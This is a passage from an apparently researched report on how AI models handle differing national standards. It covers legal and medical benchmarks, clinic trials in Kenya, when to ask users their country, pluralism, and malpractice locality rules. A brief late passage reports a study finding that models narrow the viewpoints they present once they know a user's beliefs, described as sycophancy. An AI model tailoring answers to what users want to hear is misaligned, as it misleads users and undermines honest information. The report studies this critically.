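The International edition also draws on guidelines from several places, including Britain, Europe, Australasia and even America, rather than on one country's standard. Some topics rely mainly on British and European guidelines, but a plan could still match the edition and depart from NICE. The International score therefore measures how well a model moves away from American practice when it should, which is easier than following British or Australian guidelines in particular. The neuroradiology audit, which used individual national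 guidelines, found the same preference for American ones in a much smaller set of cases.

### One purchase under three laws

Whether a 16-year-old is bound by a contract for a paid website membership depends on local law. In China, it may depend on whether the teenager's guardian ratifies the contract. In California, the teenager may be able to cancel it. German law may require a parent or other legal representative to consent beforehand or approve it afterwards. The Chinese and German rules are similar enough that a model could easily confuse them.

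*CROSSLEX* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 55 legal issues of this kind, from contracts to criminal law. Legally trained reviewers checked its 6,149 questions. In some, the model has to give the outcome under one named country's law. In others, it chooses among several complete sets of outcomes for China, California and Germany. In the matching task, it assigns a conclusion from a shared pool to each place and scores only if all three are right.

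| Model | One place named | Pick the correct set | Match each conclusion to its place |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.3% | 98.7% | 86.9% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 97.8% | 99.6% | 71.8% |
| GPT-5.6 | 99.6% | 98.1% | 43.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 99.1% | 40.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.1% | 97.0% | 27.6% |

A model that can work out only the Californian outcome may be able to pick the right set by ruling out every set that gets California wrong, without working out the German outcome. This shortcut doesn't work for matching.

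Yang and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the rules but mix up which legal system each rule belongs to. This is plausible for Llama, which assigned the right conclusion to California 78% of the time but to China only 42%, as one would expect of a model that has learned some legal systems better than others.

GPT-5.6's results are stranger. It answered 47.6% of the matching questions correctly for China, 46.6% for California and 50.7% for Germany, and it got all three right in 43.7%. If these figures cover the same questions, it got all three wrong in at least 42%. Confusing Chinese and German law would not by itself explain this, because the model would still have got California right.

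The researchers kept a question only if GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 all gave the same answer with suitable legal sources. It would be odd if the next versions of two of these models had lost the knowledge needed to answer more than half of the questions, so some of the low scores may come from how the models interpreted the matching task or formatted their replies. The selection also inflates the 99.6%, because it removed the questions on which models disagreed.

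Even so, the results suggest that a chatbot comparing countries may match the right figures to the wrong countries. For example, "Screening starts at 50 in the United States and at 40 in Britain" swaps the two starting ages and misleads readers in both countries. A grader that checks only whether both ages appear would give it full marks.

A developer could avoid most of this risk by asking the model about each place separately and using a script to put the answers under the right headings. On questions about a single place, GPT-5.6 was right 100% of the time for China and California and 98.7% for Germany. If its errors are independent, three separate answers would all be right about 99% of the time, compared with 43.7% when it did the matching itself. For Llama, the figure would be about 89% instead of 27.6%. Yang and colleagues didn't test this method, and the true figures would be lower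 because real users don't supply a list of possible answers.

The models were worse at citing the law than at stating it. The benchmark scores citations by the F1 measure, which combines precision $P$ (the share of the model's citations that are in the answer key) and recall $R$ (the share of the answer key that the model cited):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If the key lists four provisions and a model cites three, two of them correctly, then $P = 2/3$, $R = 1/2$ and $F_1 = 0.57$. GPT-5.6 scored 60% on questions about one place and 19% on matching. Yang and colleagues also calculate a combined score, which equals the $F_1$ if the answer is correct and zero otherwise. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, averaged only 52% across the three tasks. A user who looked up the sources for a comparison would often find the wrong provision or only part of the relevant law.

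Retrieving passages from the right country's law improved the combined score only a little, because the model still had to connect each passage to the right conclusion. Fine-tuning small models on the benchmark's training questions helped much more. Their citations improved substantially, and some of the models came close to or overtook much larger commercial ones. But each legal issue appears in seven versions with different facts, and the researchers divided these versions between training and testing, so a small model could have learned which statute goes with each of the 55 issues. Testing it on issues absent from its training would show whether it had learned anything more general.

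### Training a model on Brazilian guidelines

Brazil's public health system serves more than 200 million people, and its managers have to follow official guidelines from the Ministry of Health. Abonizio, Lopes and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare*, tried to teach these guidelines to Qwen2.5-14B, a fairly small open model:

1. They collected all 178 guidelines, about 5.4 million tokens (words or pieces of words) after they shortened the longest ones.
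2. Four other language models rewrote each guideline as paraphrases and encyclopedia-style articles. For half the guidelines, they also wrote questions and answers. This expanded the text to about 70 million tokens.
3. Qwen trained on the new text by predicting the next token, as in its original training.
4. In a final stage of reinforcement learning, Qwen judged whether statements about the guidelines were true. It earned a reward for a correct verdict with at least 50 words of reasoning.

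The team wrote two tests. The first, HealthBench-BR, is not an adaptation of OpenAI's HealthBench. It has equal numbers of true and false statements, so guessing would score 50%. The false statements change a detail such as a dose. The second test has open questions, and GPT-4.1 graded the responses against a reference answer. The scores below are for the guidelines without training questions.

| | True or false | Open questions |
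| --- | --- | --- |
| Original Qwen | 59.4% | 27.9% |
| Original Qwen with retrieved passages | 90.0% | 86.7% |
| After training on the rewritten guidelines | 71.1% | 86.3% |
| After reinforcement learning as well | 83.9% | 85.4% |
| After both, with retrieved passages | 95.3% | 93.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro without retrieved passages | 79.3% | 80.0% |

(The team tried two ways of searching the guidelines. The rows with retrieved passages give the better result for each test.)

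Abonizio and colleagues emphasize that their small model beat much larger ones, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. But the original Qwen did even better when it was given relevant passages from the guidelines, and training then added another 5 to 7 points. A hospital with a searchable collection of national guidelines should therefore start with retrieval, which needs no training. The large models answered without these passages, so the comparison doesn't show that Qwen would beat them if they had the same documents.

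Training on the guidelines also made the model less likely to use what it retrieved. With the same search method, the original Qwen scored 90.0% on the true-or-false test and the trained version scored 73.9%, apparently because it relied on its memory rather than the passages. Reinforcement learning reversed this and raised the score to 95.3%. The problem could return when the ministry revises a guideline, because the passage would contradict what the model had memorized. A developer should test for this by attaching a guideline with a changed dose and seeing which dose the model gives.

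The model lost some of its other skills. By the time reinforcement learning began, its average on five unrelated tests had fallen from 68.8% to 64.1%, and its score for following instructions from 79.7% to 69.3%.

Every guideline in the tests had appeared in the training text in some form, so the scores measure how well the model learned these 178 documents, not how well it would treat Brazilian patients. The team also didn't test whether the model applies Brazilian guidelines only in Brazil. Someone in Lisbon who asks in Portuguese might now get the dose recommended in Brazil, even if she says where she lives.

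### AI advice in Kenyan clinics

Following a guideline more closely is useful only if patients benefit. The best evidence on whether they do comes from Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its staff are clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a supervised internship and treat conditions ranging from coughs to high blood pressure.

Penda's software, AI Consult, sends the visit notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o each time the officer completes a section. The model returns green for no concern, yellow for advice the officer may open, or red for a warning the officer has to read. The officer makes every decision. Penda adapted the system to Kenya by putting a summary of the relevant guidelines and examples of good warnings into the model's instructions. After feedback from staff, Penda also stopped the model from asking for tests that the clinics don't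 offer.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied 39,849 visits at Penda, which had randomly given about half of its officers access to the system. Physicians reviewed a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had used it. In the main study period, they found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with AI, with one visit with a treatment error avoided for every 14 visits. Eight days after their visits, 3.8% of the patients in the AI group who answered a follow-up call said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

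OpenAI paid for the study, took part in the analysis, and selected the 108 reviewers, only 29 of whom came from Kenya. The reviewers knew the visits took place in Kenya and what resources the clinics had, but a foreign physician could still have judged a prescription by the habits of their own country. If GPT-4o moved the officers' decisions toward those habits, foreign reviewers would have counted the change as an improvement. Comparing the Kenyan reviewers' ratings with everyone else's would test this.

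A later trial avoided the problem by using six family physicians registered in Kenya who had worked there for at least ten years. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, defined as the patient returning with the same symptoms, needing more urgent care, or suffering harm such as a missed diagnosis.

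Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. But the two groups were unevenly spread across clinics, and after adjusting for the clinic and the officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI. The 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the difference was not statistically significant. The system could plausibly do anything from preventing 13 failures per 1,000 patients to causing one extra. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1%. The results make a large benefit unlikely but don't rule out a small one.

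The Kenyan physicians found better decisions in the notes when AI was used. The odds that a treatment plan earned a higher rating were 71% greater with AI, so foreign reviewers can't fully explain the improvement in the earlier study. The physicians also judged 92% of a sample of 1,000 red warnings mostly or entirely safe and appropriate. The officers fully followed the advice in only about a fifth of those cases, which may be one reason better advice did so little for patients.

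The trial also measured several decisions that guidelines cover directly, and these didn't improve. Among patients with a fever, antibiotic treatment was correct, which could mean giving none, for 42% in the AI group and 46% in the other group. In the AI group, six of the 30 patients who received malaria drugs had a negative test or no test, compared with seven of 29 in the other group. These groups are too small to settle whether the system brought treatment closer to Kenyan guidelines, but there is no sign that it did.

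There may also have been less to improve at Penda than elsewhere. In 2019 and 2020, it added reminders for some common conditions to its records software, using fixed decision rules and no language model. Korom and colleagues report that adherence to guidelines rose from a national baseline of 40% to over 90% within a year, helped by other quality work at the same time. For a few common conditions with clear national rules, a simple checklist may be enough.

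Neither study can show how much local adaptation contributed, because both compared an adapted AI system with no AI. GPT-4o might have caught most of the same errors without Kenyan guidelines in its instructions, since a missing blood pressure reading is a mistake in any country. *Benchmarking Large Language Models and Clinicians Using Locally Generated Primary Healthcare Vignettes* supports this somewhat. Physicians rated, on a scale of 1 to 5, how well answers to 507 written cases from Kenya matched guidelines. Five models, none of them made specifically for Kenya, averaged between 4.25 and 4.72, while Kenyan clinicians averaged 2.86.

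To separate the two effects, a trial would need a third group of officers using the same model without the Kenyan material. The difference between the two AI groups would be the effect of local adaptation. It would probably be smaller than the effect of AI as a whole, which was too small for a trial of nearly 10,000 patients to detect. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting modest differences in hospital admissions and deaths could take more than 100,000 patients.

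A cheaper experiment could at least measure the quality of the advice. In the 2025 study, AI Consult also ran silently for officers who couldn't see its warnings. Penda could silently run two versions on the same visits, one with the Kenyan guidelines and one without, and have Kenyan physicians compare the warnings without knowing which version produced them. If the physicians saw no difference, the guidelines would add little. If they preferred the version with the guidelines mainly for malaria and antibiotics, for example, Penda would know which guidelines matter most.

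## When should users be shown that countries disagree?

American and British guidelines set different starting ages for mammograms, so what a model should tell a 42-year-old can depend on where she lives. If she hasn't said, the model should ask when a wrong guess is likely enough, or harmful enough, to justify the extra message. Otherwise, it can often name the country it has assumed or briefly compare two countries' guidelines. These recommendations are partly guesswork, because experiments on conflicting health advice haven't used advice from different countries.

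### Four ways to answer

| Behavior | Sample answer |
| --- | --- |
| Ask for the country | "Which country's health system do you use? The age at which routine screening starts depends on it." |
| Answer and state the assumed country | "In the United States, you are due for a mammogram now and then every two years. If you live elsewhere, tell me where, because the starting age may be different." |
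| Compare two or three countries | "In the United States, routine screening starts at 40. In England, the NHS sends the first invitation between 50 and 53. Follow the schedule of the system you use." |
| Give only general advice | "Mammograms can find cancer early, but they also cause false alarms. Ask your doctor when you should start." |

(Any of these answers could add that she should see a doctor soon if she notices a lump, which is good advice in both countries.)

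Asking the user which country she is in leads to the right answer but requires another message from her. If the model states the country it has assumed, most users get what they need at once, as long as it usually guesses right, and the others have a chance to notice the mistake. Comparing the countries' rules works for both the American and the British woman, but each has to read a rule that doesn't apply to her. The general advice is right everywhere but doesn't tell the American woman that she is due now.

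Wang and Suresh found that chatbots often assume the user's country from their language. When a model has to answer before it knows the country, they suggest that it briefly compare countries' rules. If it gives one country's rules, it should name that country at the start. They also warn that asking users frequent questions burdens them, especially newcomers who don't know the official terms, and that long comparisons are hard to read.

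The test data show that a short instruction can change which behavior users get. In one round, all seven models were told to answer "directly and concisely".

| English answers from | Compared several countries | Gave only general principles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese models, no instruction | 61% | 13% |
| Chinese models, told to be concise | 27% | 52% |
| American models, no instruction | 35% | 35% |
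| American models, told to be concise | 29% | 40% |

When given the instruction, the Chinese models mostly dropped the comparison and kept the generalities. A developer that wants short comparisons should therefore ask for them explicitly. The study can't show how often the models asked for the user's country, because the annotators had no separate label for clarifying questions.

### When a question is worth asking

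Let $p$ be the chance that the model would assume the wrong country, $H$ the harm of an answer for the wrong country, and $c$ the cost of asking, including the chance that the user gives up. The model should ask if

$$pH > c$$

Suppose that asking users which country they are in does a harm of 1, and that the model has a 20% chance of guessing wrong. If a wrong-country answer does a harm of 10, guessing does an average harm of 2, so the model should ask. If a wrong-country answer does a harm of only 2, guessing does an average harm of 0.4, so the model should answer without asking. The break-even chance of a wrong guess is $c/H$, where $c$ is the harm from asking and $H$ is the harm from a wrong-country answer. This is 10% for the more harmful mistake and 50% for the less harmful one.

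For the mammogram question, the harm depends on which country the model would assume. The numbers below are invented, but the difference between the two mistakes is realistic.

| | Model would assume the US | Model would assume Britain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that this is wrong | 20% | 20% |
| Result of the mistake | A British woman calls her GP and learns that she isn't due | An American woman goes without routine screening for eight years |
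| Harm | 2 | 10 |
| Average harm of guessing | 0.4 | 2 |
| Best choice if asking costs 1 | Answer | Ask |

The 20% has to be the chance for this user, not the average for everyone who asks about mammograms. If she writes "my GP", the chance that she isn't British might fall to 2%. The average harm of assuming she is British would then be only 0.2, and asking which country she's in would waste her time.

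In an emergency, asking which country the user is in before giving advice is much riskier. A man with chest pain should hear at once that he needs to call an ambulance, which is right in every country. The model can then ask where he is if he doesn't know the number.

The rule compares asking with answering without naming a country. Answering and stating the assumed country may be better than either. If a share $d$ of the users with the wrong country notice the stated country and correct it, the average harm falls to $p(1-d)H$. With a 20% chance of error and a harm of 10, this is less than the burden of asking if more than half of those users notice and correct it. Counting the extra message they have to send raises the required share from 50% to 56%. Wang and Suresh studied only the models' answers, so their audit can't show how many users would notice.

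Showing both countries' rules can also be better than asking users where they work when only two countries are likely. Suppose the extra sentence is a burden of 0.3 to each reader, a question is a burden of 1, and following the wrong country's rule does a harm of 10. If 3% of readers follow the wrong rule, the comparison has an average harm of 0.3 + 0.03 × 10 = 0.6, which is less than the 1 for asking. More readers would follow the wrong rule if the model attached the right rules to the wrong countries, as some models do. For a therapist's duty to warn, which can differ between American states, the model should ask, since few therapists would read 50 entries to find their own.

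### How people react to conflicting advice

Many people encounter conflicting health advice within their own country. *Conflicting health information* summarizes research in which about 50–75% of patients perceived conflicts over cancer screening guidelines.

Some people find conflicting advice confusing. In 2009, the US Preventive Services Task Force advised against routine mammograms for women in their forties, while other American organizations still recommended them. *Patient understanding of the revised USPSTF screening mammogram guidelines* reports a survey of 150 patients at an American medical center a few months later. About two-thirds said they were more confused about when and how often to be screened, and 41% were more anxious about mammograms. But 75% didn't expect to change their schedule. The survey had no comparison group. These patients had also seen their own country's advice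 change amid heavy news coverage, so learning that England has a different schedule might be much less unsettling.

A bigger worry is that confusion about one topic spreads to others. Rebekah Nagler, who studies health communication, proposed in 2014 that conflicting advice confuses people and then causes a backlash that leads them to reject unrelated health recommendations too. If she is right, a chatbot that compared screening ages could make some users less willing to listen to advice about smoking. Jesch (2023) reports in *Cascade of confusion* that observational studies support this chain of effects, but that it doesn't appear consistently in experiments. One possible reason is that people who already distrust health advice are more likely to notice conflicts in it.

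Conflicting messages can also make people less interested in a topic. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Conflicting messages lower desire to share health information* describes an experiment in which people read stories or posts on health topics. Those who saw conflicting messages were less likely to say they would share or look for information on the topic in the next month. This would be a problem for a chatbot that compares countries' standards and leaves the user to find out more about her own country's.

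Schoenborn, Gollust and colleagues, including Nagler, tested messages about mammograms in *The effect of conflicting versus consistent messaging on older women's support* (2025). They randomly assigned 3,809 American women aged 65 or over to three groups. One group saw no messages, and another saw only messages in favor of stopping screening at an older age. The third group saw conflicting messages, first one in favor of continuing and then one in favor of stopping. The women then rated, on a 7-point scale, how much they supported stopping for a hypothetical older woman.

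| Messages | Average support for stopping |
| --- | --- |
| None | 2.68 |
| Conflicting | 3.87 |
| Consistent | 4.17 |

The increase in the conflicting group was still 80% as large as in the group that saw consistent messages. The two groups differed by about 0.15 standard deviations, which is small, and few women reported confusion or distrust. However, the conflicting group saw the message in favor of stopping last, so the opposite order might have had a different effect.

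The wording of a disclosure may matter as much as the decision to disclose. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, ran four online experiments with 4,249 people. In one, participants read that about 1,484,000 people in Britain were unemployed. Some also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, while others read instead that the number "could be somewhat higher or lower". The combined results, in standard deviations, were as follows:

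| Form of the uncertainty | Change in trust in the number | Change in trust in the source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Range | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| Words | −0.55 | −0.21 |

The −0.03 could easily be due to chance. In another experiment, with 1,531 readers of the *BBC News* website, adding a range to the unemployment rate had no measurable effect on trust in either the number or the statisticians. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) found much the same with COVID-19 statistics and 10,519 people. A range may have slightly lowered trust in the number, but it didn't affect trust in the source.

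By analogy with giving a range around an unemployment figure, telling users "40 in the United States, about 50 in England" is probably safer than telling them "experts disagree about when to start". The analogy is loose because a range around an unemployment figure means that nobody knows the exact number, whereas anyone can look up when the NHS sends its invitations.

People also interpret uncertainty differently. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reviews several studies of how people react when a government gives a range for an environmental health risk. In these studies, 25–49% of participants took the range as a sign of honesty and competence, and 8–20% took it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. The review also describes small focus groups that saw a graph of how much mammograms reduce deaths from breast cancer. Showing the margin of error confused women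 with less education and lowered their trust in the information, while women with more education generally wanted to see it.

A chatbot should therefore explain briefly why two countries differ, so users don't have to guess. For mammograms, it could say that the British program has to consider cost and the American panel doesn't.

None of these experiments tested disagreement between countries. Even *Awareness of and reactions to mammography controversy among immigrant women*, which used focus groups, was about a dispute among American organizations.

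The results may not apply here, because naming the countries can remove the conflict. *Conflictive Uncertainty*, a framework for studying why people dislike conflicting information, defines such information as two or more logically inconsistent propositions. "Start at 40" and "start at 50" are inconsistent, but "screening starts at 40 in the United States" and "screening starts at about 50 in England" are both true, so a woman who knows which health system she uses has no contradiction to resolve.

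Researchers could test this by showing American and British women one of the four sample answers each and asking what they would do next. If 80% chose the right step after one answer and 85% after another, the experiment would need about 900 women per answer to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is 3,600 women in total, slightly fewer than Schoenborn and colleagues recruited.

### Showing every reasonable answer

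Some researchers want models to present disagreement routinely. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, call a model *Overton pluralistic* if it gives all the reasonable answers to a question instead of choosing one. The name comes from the Overton window, the political science term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable.

Sorensen and colleagues propose Overton pluralism for questions that have no single correct answer, such as many requests for advice. Their definition depends on distinguishing correct answers from reasonable ones. An answer is *correct* if someone can verify it conclusively or the overwhelming majority of people would agree with it. It is *reasonable* if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or a significant part of the population would agree with it.

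Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, measured it with 1,208 people in the United States, 60 questions on politics and values, and eight models:

1. Each participant wrote a short answer to three of the questions and rated, from 1 to 5, how well each model's answer represented their own view.
2. Participants also voted on each other's statements, and an algorithm grouped people who tended to agree.
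3. A model's answer *covered* a group's viewpoint if the group gave it an average rating of at least 4.
4. The model's score was the share of viewpoints that it covered, averaged over all the questions.

On gun control, for example, the participants held six viewpoints. An answer covering only two of them would score 2/6, or 0.33. A second version of the score weights each viewpoint by its popularity. If 61% of participants held one of the two viewpoints and 5% held the other, the answer would score 0.66 on this version.

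The eight models averaged 0.39 on the unweighted score, and even their best answers combined covered only 69% of viewpoints. These models are now old (they include GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet), so newer ones may do better. Models with higher coverage also tended to seem more politically slanted (correlation −0.41 across seven models). Seven models are too few to be confident, but the pattern makes sense because a bland centrist answer can seem neutral while representing hardly anyone.

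Nobody seems to have applied Overton pluralism to differences between countries. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) reviewed 70 works and found four on Overton pluralism that met their criteria, none of which compared countries or regions. They also argue that researchers need evidence that real people hold or accept each viewpoint, not just a count of viewpoints.

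For professional standards, the score would reward a chatbot for including standards that don't apply to the user. Suppose the window for the mammogram question contains the American and British starting ages. If the chatbot tells a woman in Leeds only about the British program, it covers half the window and scores 0.5. Adding the American schedule would raise the score to 1.0 without telling her anything more about her own invitation. Once she has said where she lives, "The NHS will first invite you between 50 and 53" is a correct answer by Sorensen and colleagues' definition because anyone can check it, and there is no longer a range of reasonable answers to cover.

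Sorensen and colleagues describe another kind of pluralism that suits her better, in which a *steerable* model faithfully reflects an attribute that someone specifies. Their examples are cultures, schools of thought and values, but a jurisdiction could work in the same way. Localizing an answer requires this kind of steering.

If the woman in Leeds hasn't named a country, a comparison does resemble an Overton-pluralistic answer. But she needs to find the rule that applies to her, which is different from feeling that the answer represents her view, and some scoring methods would miss this difference. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) changed the instructions for an automated judge, which originally had to decide whether a user would feel that the *whole* answer represented her view. Under the new instructions, an answer passes if it contains at least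 one clear perspective that matches hers. This is sensible for an answer meant to contain several perspectives, but a paragraph about ten countries would pass if it included Britain, even if the woman in Leeds took the Canadian rule for her own. A test of country comparisons should check whether users can identify the rule that applies to them.

The range of professional standards a user is shown should narrow when she reveals her country, but not when she reveals her opinion. A model has good reason to leave out the American screening schedule if she says she lives in Leeds, but not if she only says that she thinks screening before 50 is pointless. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* found that models cover fewer viewpoints once they know what the user believes, and attributes this to sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

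### When the model already knows the country

Even when a user's country is clear, another country's standard can be useful to her, particularly if her choice depends on her values. Inside Precision Medicine's *Younger women may delay mammography when informed of benefits and harms* describes a decision aid that researchers gave to 495 American women aged 39 to 49. The aid presented the recommendations of two American organizations, the benefits of screening, the risks of false alarms and overdiagnosis, and an estimate of each woman's own risk. It also included the stories of three women at different levels of risk who were deciding when to start screening.

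According to Applied Radiology's *Women in 40s May Delay Mammography When Informed About Benefits, Harms* (2024), the women who wanted to delay screening after using the aid had a lower risk of breast cancer than those who wanted it at their current age, so they seem to have used the information sensibly. The aid combined so many elements that the study can't show what the conflicting recommendations contributed. A British woman deciding whether to pay for an early mammogram could use the same kind of information, and the American recommendation would show her that starting at 40 is a serious option.

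Disclosure can also help when a treatment is available abroad. A patient in Berlin whose genes exclude him from the European approval of the Alzheimer's drug lecanemab may still qualify for it in Boston. He may want to know this if he can afford to travel. The chatbot should also explain that European regulators excluded patients like him for safety reasons, because otherwise the American rule would simply look more generous.

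Another case is when the local rule is under revision. By the time a 42-year-old woman in Leeds turns 47, the first mortality results from England's AgeX trial, which includes screening from 47, should be out. The chatbot can tell her that the starting age might change and that she should check again in a few years, without predicting the outcome.

These additions carry risks. Sorensen and colleagues warn of *false balance*, which makes a weak position look as well supported as a strong one, and suggest stating how much support each answer has. A chatbot might also report a disagreement that doesn't exist. *PERSPECTRA* (2026), a test of how well models recognize different opinions, found that they tend to overestimate the number of distinct viewpoints. Such a model could mistake two wordings of the same recommendation for two national standards. To prevent this, a developer could require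 the model to find a current guideline from each country before mentioning a difference.

Describing disagreements between countries can also make answers too long. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* found that alignment training already shifts models toward longer answers that combine information the original model would have spread over several answers. If every answer also covered foreign guidelines, users might miss the sentence that applies to them.

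The model can limit confusion by giving the rule in the user's country first and describing the foreign one briefly. It could tell the woman in Leeds: "The NHS will send your first invitation between 50 and 53. In the United States, routine screening starts at 40. American estimates suggest this prevents about one more death per 1,000 women but causes about 500 more false alarms. If breast cancer runs in your family, talk to your GP now." If she had asked only when to expect her invitation, the first sentence would be enough.

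## Should a model follow a local standard that is outdated, contested or unjust?

A model should normally tell users what the standard is in their own country, even if it is a bad one, because the standard affects what their doctors will do, what their insurers will pay for and sometimes whether they could be arrested. But the model can report a standard without recommending it. If the standard is out of date or reflects only a shortage of money, or if authorities in the country contradict each other, the model should say so and explain what better care or evidence exists.

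### Reasons to follow the local standard

Suppose a nurse in a rural clinic in Malawi asks what to do for a woman with sudden weakness on one side of her body. In Boston, the first step would be an immediate brain scan. If the nearest scanner is many hours away, an answer that starts with the scan gives the nurse nothing to do in the meantime, so the model should plan around what the clinic has. But it should still say that the woman needs a scan, because her family may be able to drive her to one and needs that information to decide.

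Democratic authority is another reason to follow a local standard. When NICE advised against paying for the Alzheimer's drug lecanemab, it was deciding how to spend British taxpayers' money, and an AI company in San Francisco has no mandate to overrule it. This authority covers budgets and values, but not whether the drug slows dementia. Many governments also lack it because they don't answer to voters.

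Doctors who depart from the local standard may also have to defend the decision in court or before a licensing board, while there is no such consequence for the chatbot that suggested it. This is a good reason to warn a doctor that a treatment is unusual locally, though standards usually leave some room for judgment. It is a poor reason to hide the treatment from patients, since they don't risk losing a license.

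Finally, the user's own doctor will usually provide the care. If a chatbot tells a British man with a blood pressure of 134/84 that he has hypertension, his GP will tell him that he doesn't, and he may stop trusting one of them. Sometimes the GP's knowledge is out of date, and a well-informed question from the patient can prompt the GP to reconsider. The chatbot can help by giving the British rule and suggesting questions for the GP.

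### Reasons to depart from it

A model that always adapts to local resources could give patients in poorer countries worse information on top of worse care. If a doctor in Boston and a doctor in Lilongwe asked the same question, only the one in Boston would learn about the best treatment. But recommending an expensive treatment can also do harm, because a family might sell its land to pay for a drug with a small benefit. The model should therefore give the affordable plan first, then name the better option and state its likely cost and how much it would help.

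Deferring to local standards also gives a government an easy way to control what a chatbot says, by issuing false statements as official guidance. Companies can reply that the government may block them if they ignore local law, leaving users with a state-run chatbot or none. That risk may justify obeying some restrictions, but it doesn't justify hiding them from users or repeating false statements as fact.

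Outdated guidance is the hardest problem for a model to handle alone, because the model can misjudge which guidelines are outdated. In an invented example, 5% of a country's recommendations are outdated, and a model flags 80% of those and 10% of the sound ones. Of 1,000 recommendations, it flags 40 that are outdated and 95 that aren't, so only about 30% of its flags are right. If it silently replaced every recommendation it flagged, it would usually replace a sound one. If it instead gives the recommendation with its date and mentions the newer trial that casts doubt on it, a doctor can check whether the recommendation still holds.

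### How American courts gave up local custom

American courts have dealt with a similar question in malpractice law. In *Small v. Howard* (1880), the highest court in Massachusetts held that a village doctor who had treated a severe wrist wound needed only the skill of doctors in similar places, not that of eminent surgeons in large cities. This became known as the *locality rule*. It made some sense when a country doctor might have had little training, few journals and no hospital nearby.

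*Brune v. Belinkoff* (1968) shows how the locality rule could protect bad practice. An anesthesiologist in New Bedford, about 50 miles from Boston, gave a woman in labor 8 milligrams of a spinal anesthetic. Eleven hours later she fell while trying to get out of bed, and she complained of numbness and weakness in her leg. Some experts testified that good practice called for 5 milligrams or less, but 8 was customary in New Bedford. The trial judge told the jury to apply New Bedford's standard even if its doctors were only half as skilled as Boston's, and the jury sided with the anesthesiologist. The state's highest court ordered a new trial and abandoned the rule.

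By then, medical schools across the country taught much the same material, national boards certified specialists, and new research reached small towns quickly. The rule had also made it hard for patients to find an expert witness, because small-town doctors rarely wanted to testify against a colleague. And it let a handful of careless doctors set the standard that courts judged them by. A developer with four experts in a country faces the same risk, since a bad habit that all four share will look like that country's standard.

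The Massachusetts court still allowed juries to consider the resources a doctor had. Mississippi's supreme court developed this idea in *Hall v. Hilbun* (1985). It expected every doctor to have the knowledge and skill of a minimally competent doctor anywhere in the country, but took into account the facilities, staff and equipment available to a doctor when judging the care he gave.

Lewis, Gohagan and Merenstein (2007) counted 21 US states that kept some version of the locality rule. Tennessee still judges doctors by the standard of their own or a similar community, and it generally requires expert witnesses to have practiced in Tennessee or a neighboring state.

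Michael Frakes (2013) studied states that switched to a national legal standard for doctors. The change in law narrowed the gap between a state's use of various treatments and the national average by 30–50%, but he found no change in patients' health. Local habits therefore don't seem to have been much worse for patients, on average, than national ones.

A national custom can also be wrong. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the supreme court of Washington state found eye doctors negligent for not giving a young woman a simple pressure test for glaucoma, although the profession didn't routinely test people under 40. Few other courts followed the ruling, partly because judges are poorly placed to decide when a whole profession is mistaken. A chatbot should be similarly reluctant to declare a profession mistaken, but unlike a court, it can report the custom and the doubts about it without deciding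 which is right.

The distinction in *Hall* between knowledge and resources works well for chatbots. A model can use the same medical knowledge when advising the nurse in Malawi as when advising a doctor in Boston, and adapt only the plan to local resources. The rest of the analogy is weaker because American states share a drug regulator and national specialty boards, which most countries don't, and no American court would fault a Texan doctor merely for ignoring NICE guidelines.

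### The HIV trials of the 1990s

A more bitter argument in research ethics was about whether limited resources justify a lower standard in poor countries. In 1994, the ACTG 076 trial found that giving the drug AZT to pregnant women with HIV and to their newborns cut the share of infected babies from 25.5% to 8.3%. The women took pills for weeks and had an infusion during labor, and the babies took syrup for six weeks. This treatment quickly became standard in the United States, but it was too expensive and complicated for most poor countries, so researchers began testing shorter, cheaper courses there, often against a placebo.

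Peter Lurie and Sidney Wolfe of the consumer group Public Citizen criticized these trials in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1997. Of the 16 trials they identified in developing countries, 15 left some or all of the women without drugs against HIV. Lurie and Wolfe argued that because the researchers already knew AZT worked, they should have asked whether a short course worked about as well as the full one, a comparison that needs no placebo. They also argued that these countries lacked AZT because of the prices drug companies charged, so its absence wasn't a medical standard.

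Marcia Angell, the journal's executive editor, agreed and drew a comparison with the Tuskegee study, in which American government researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. She argued that researchers owe participants the same care wherever they live, because otherwise sponsors could run trials in poor countries that would be unethical at home.

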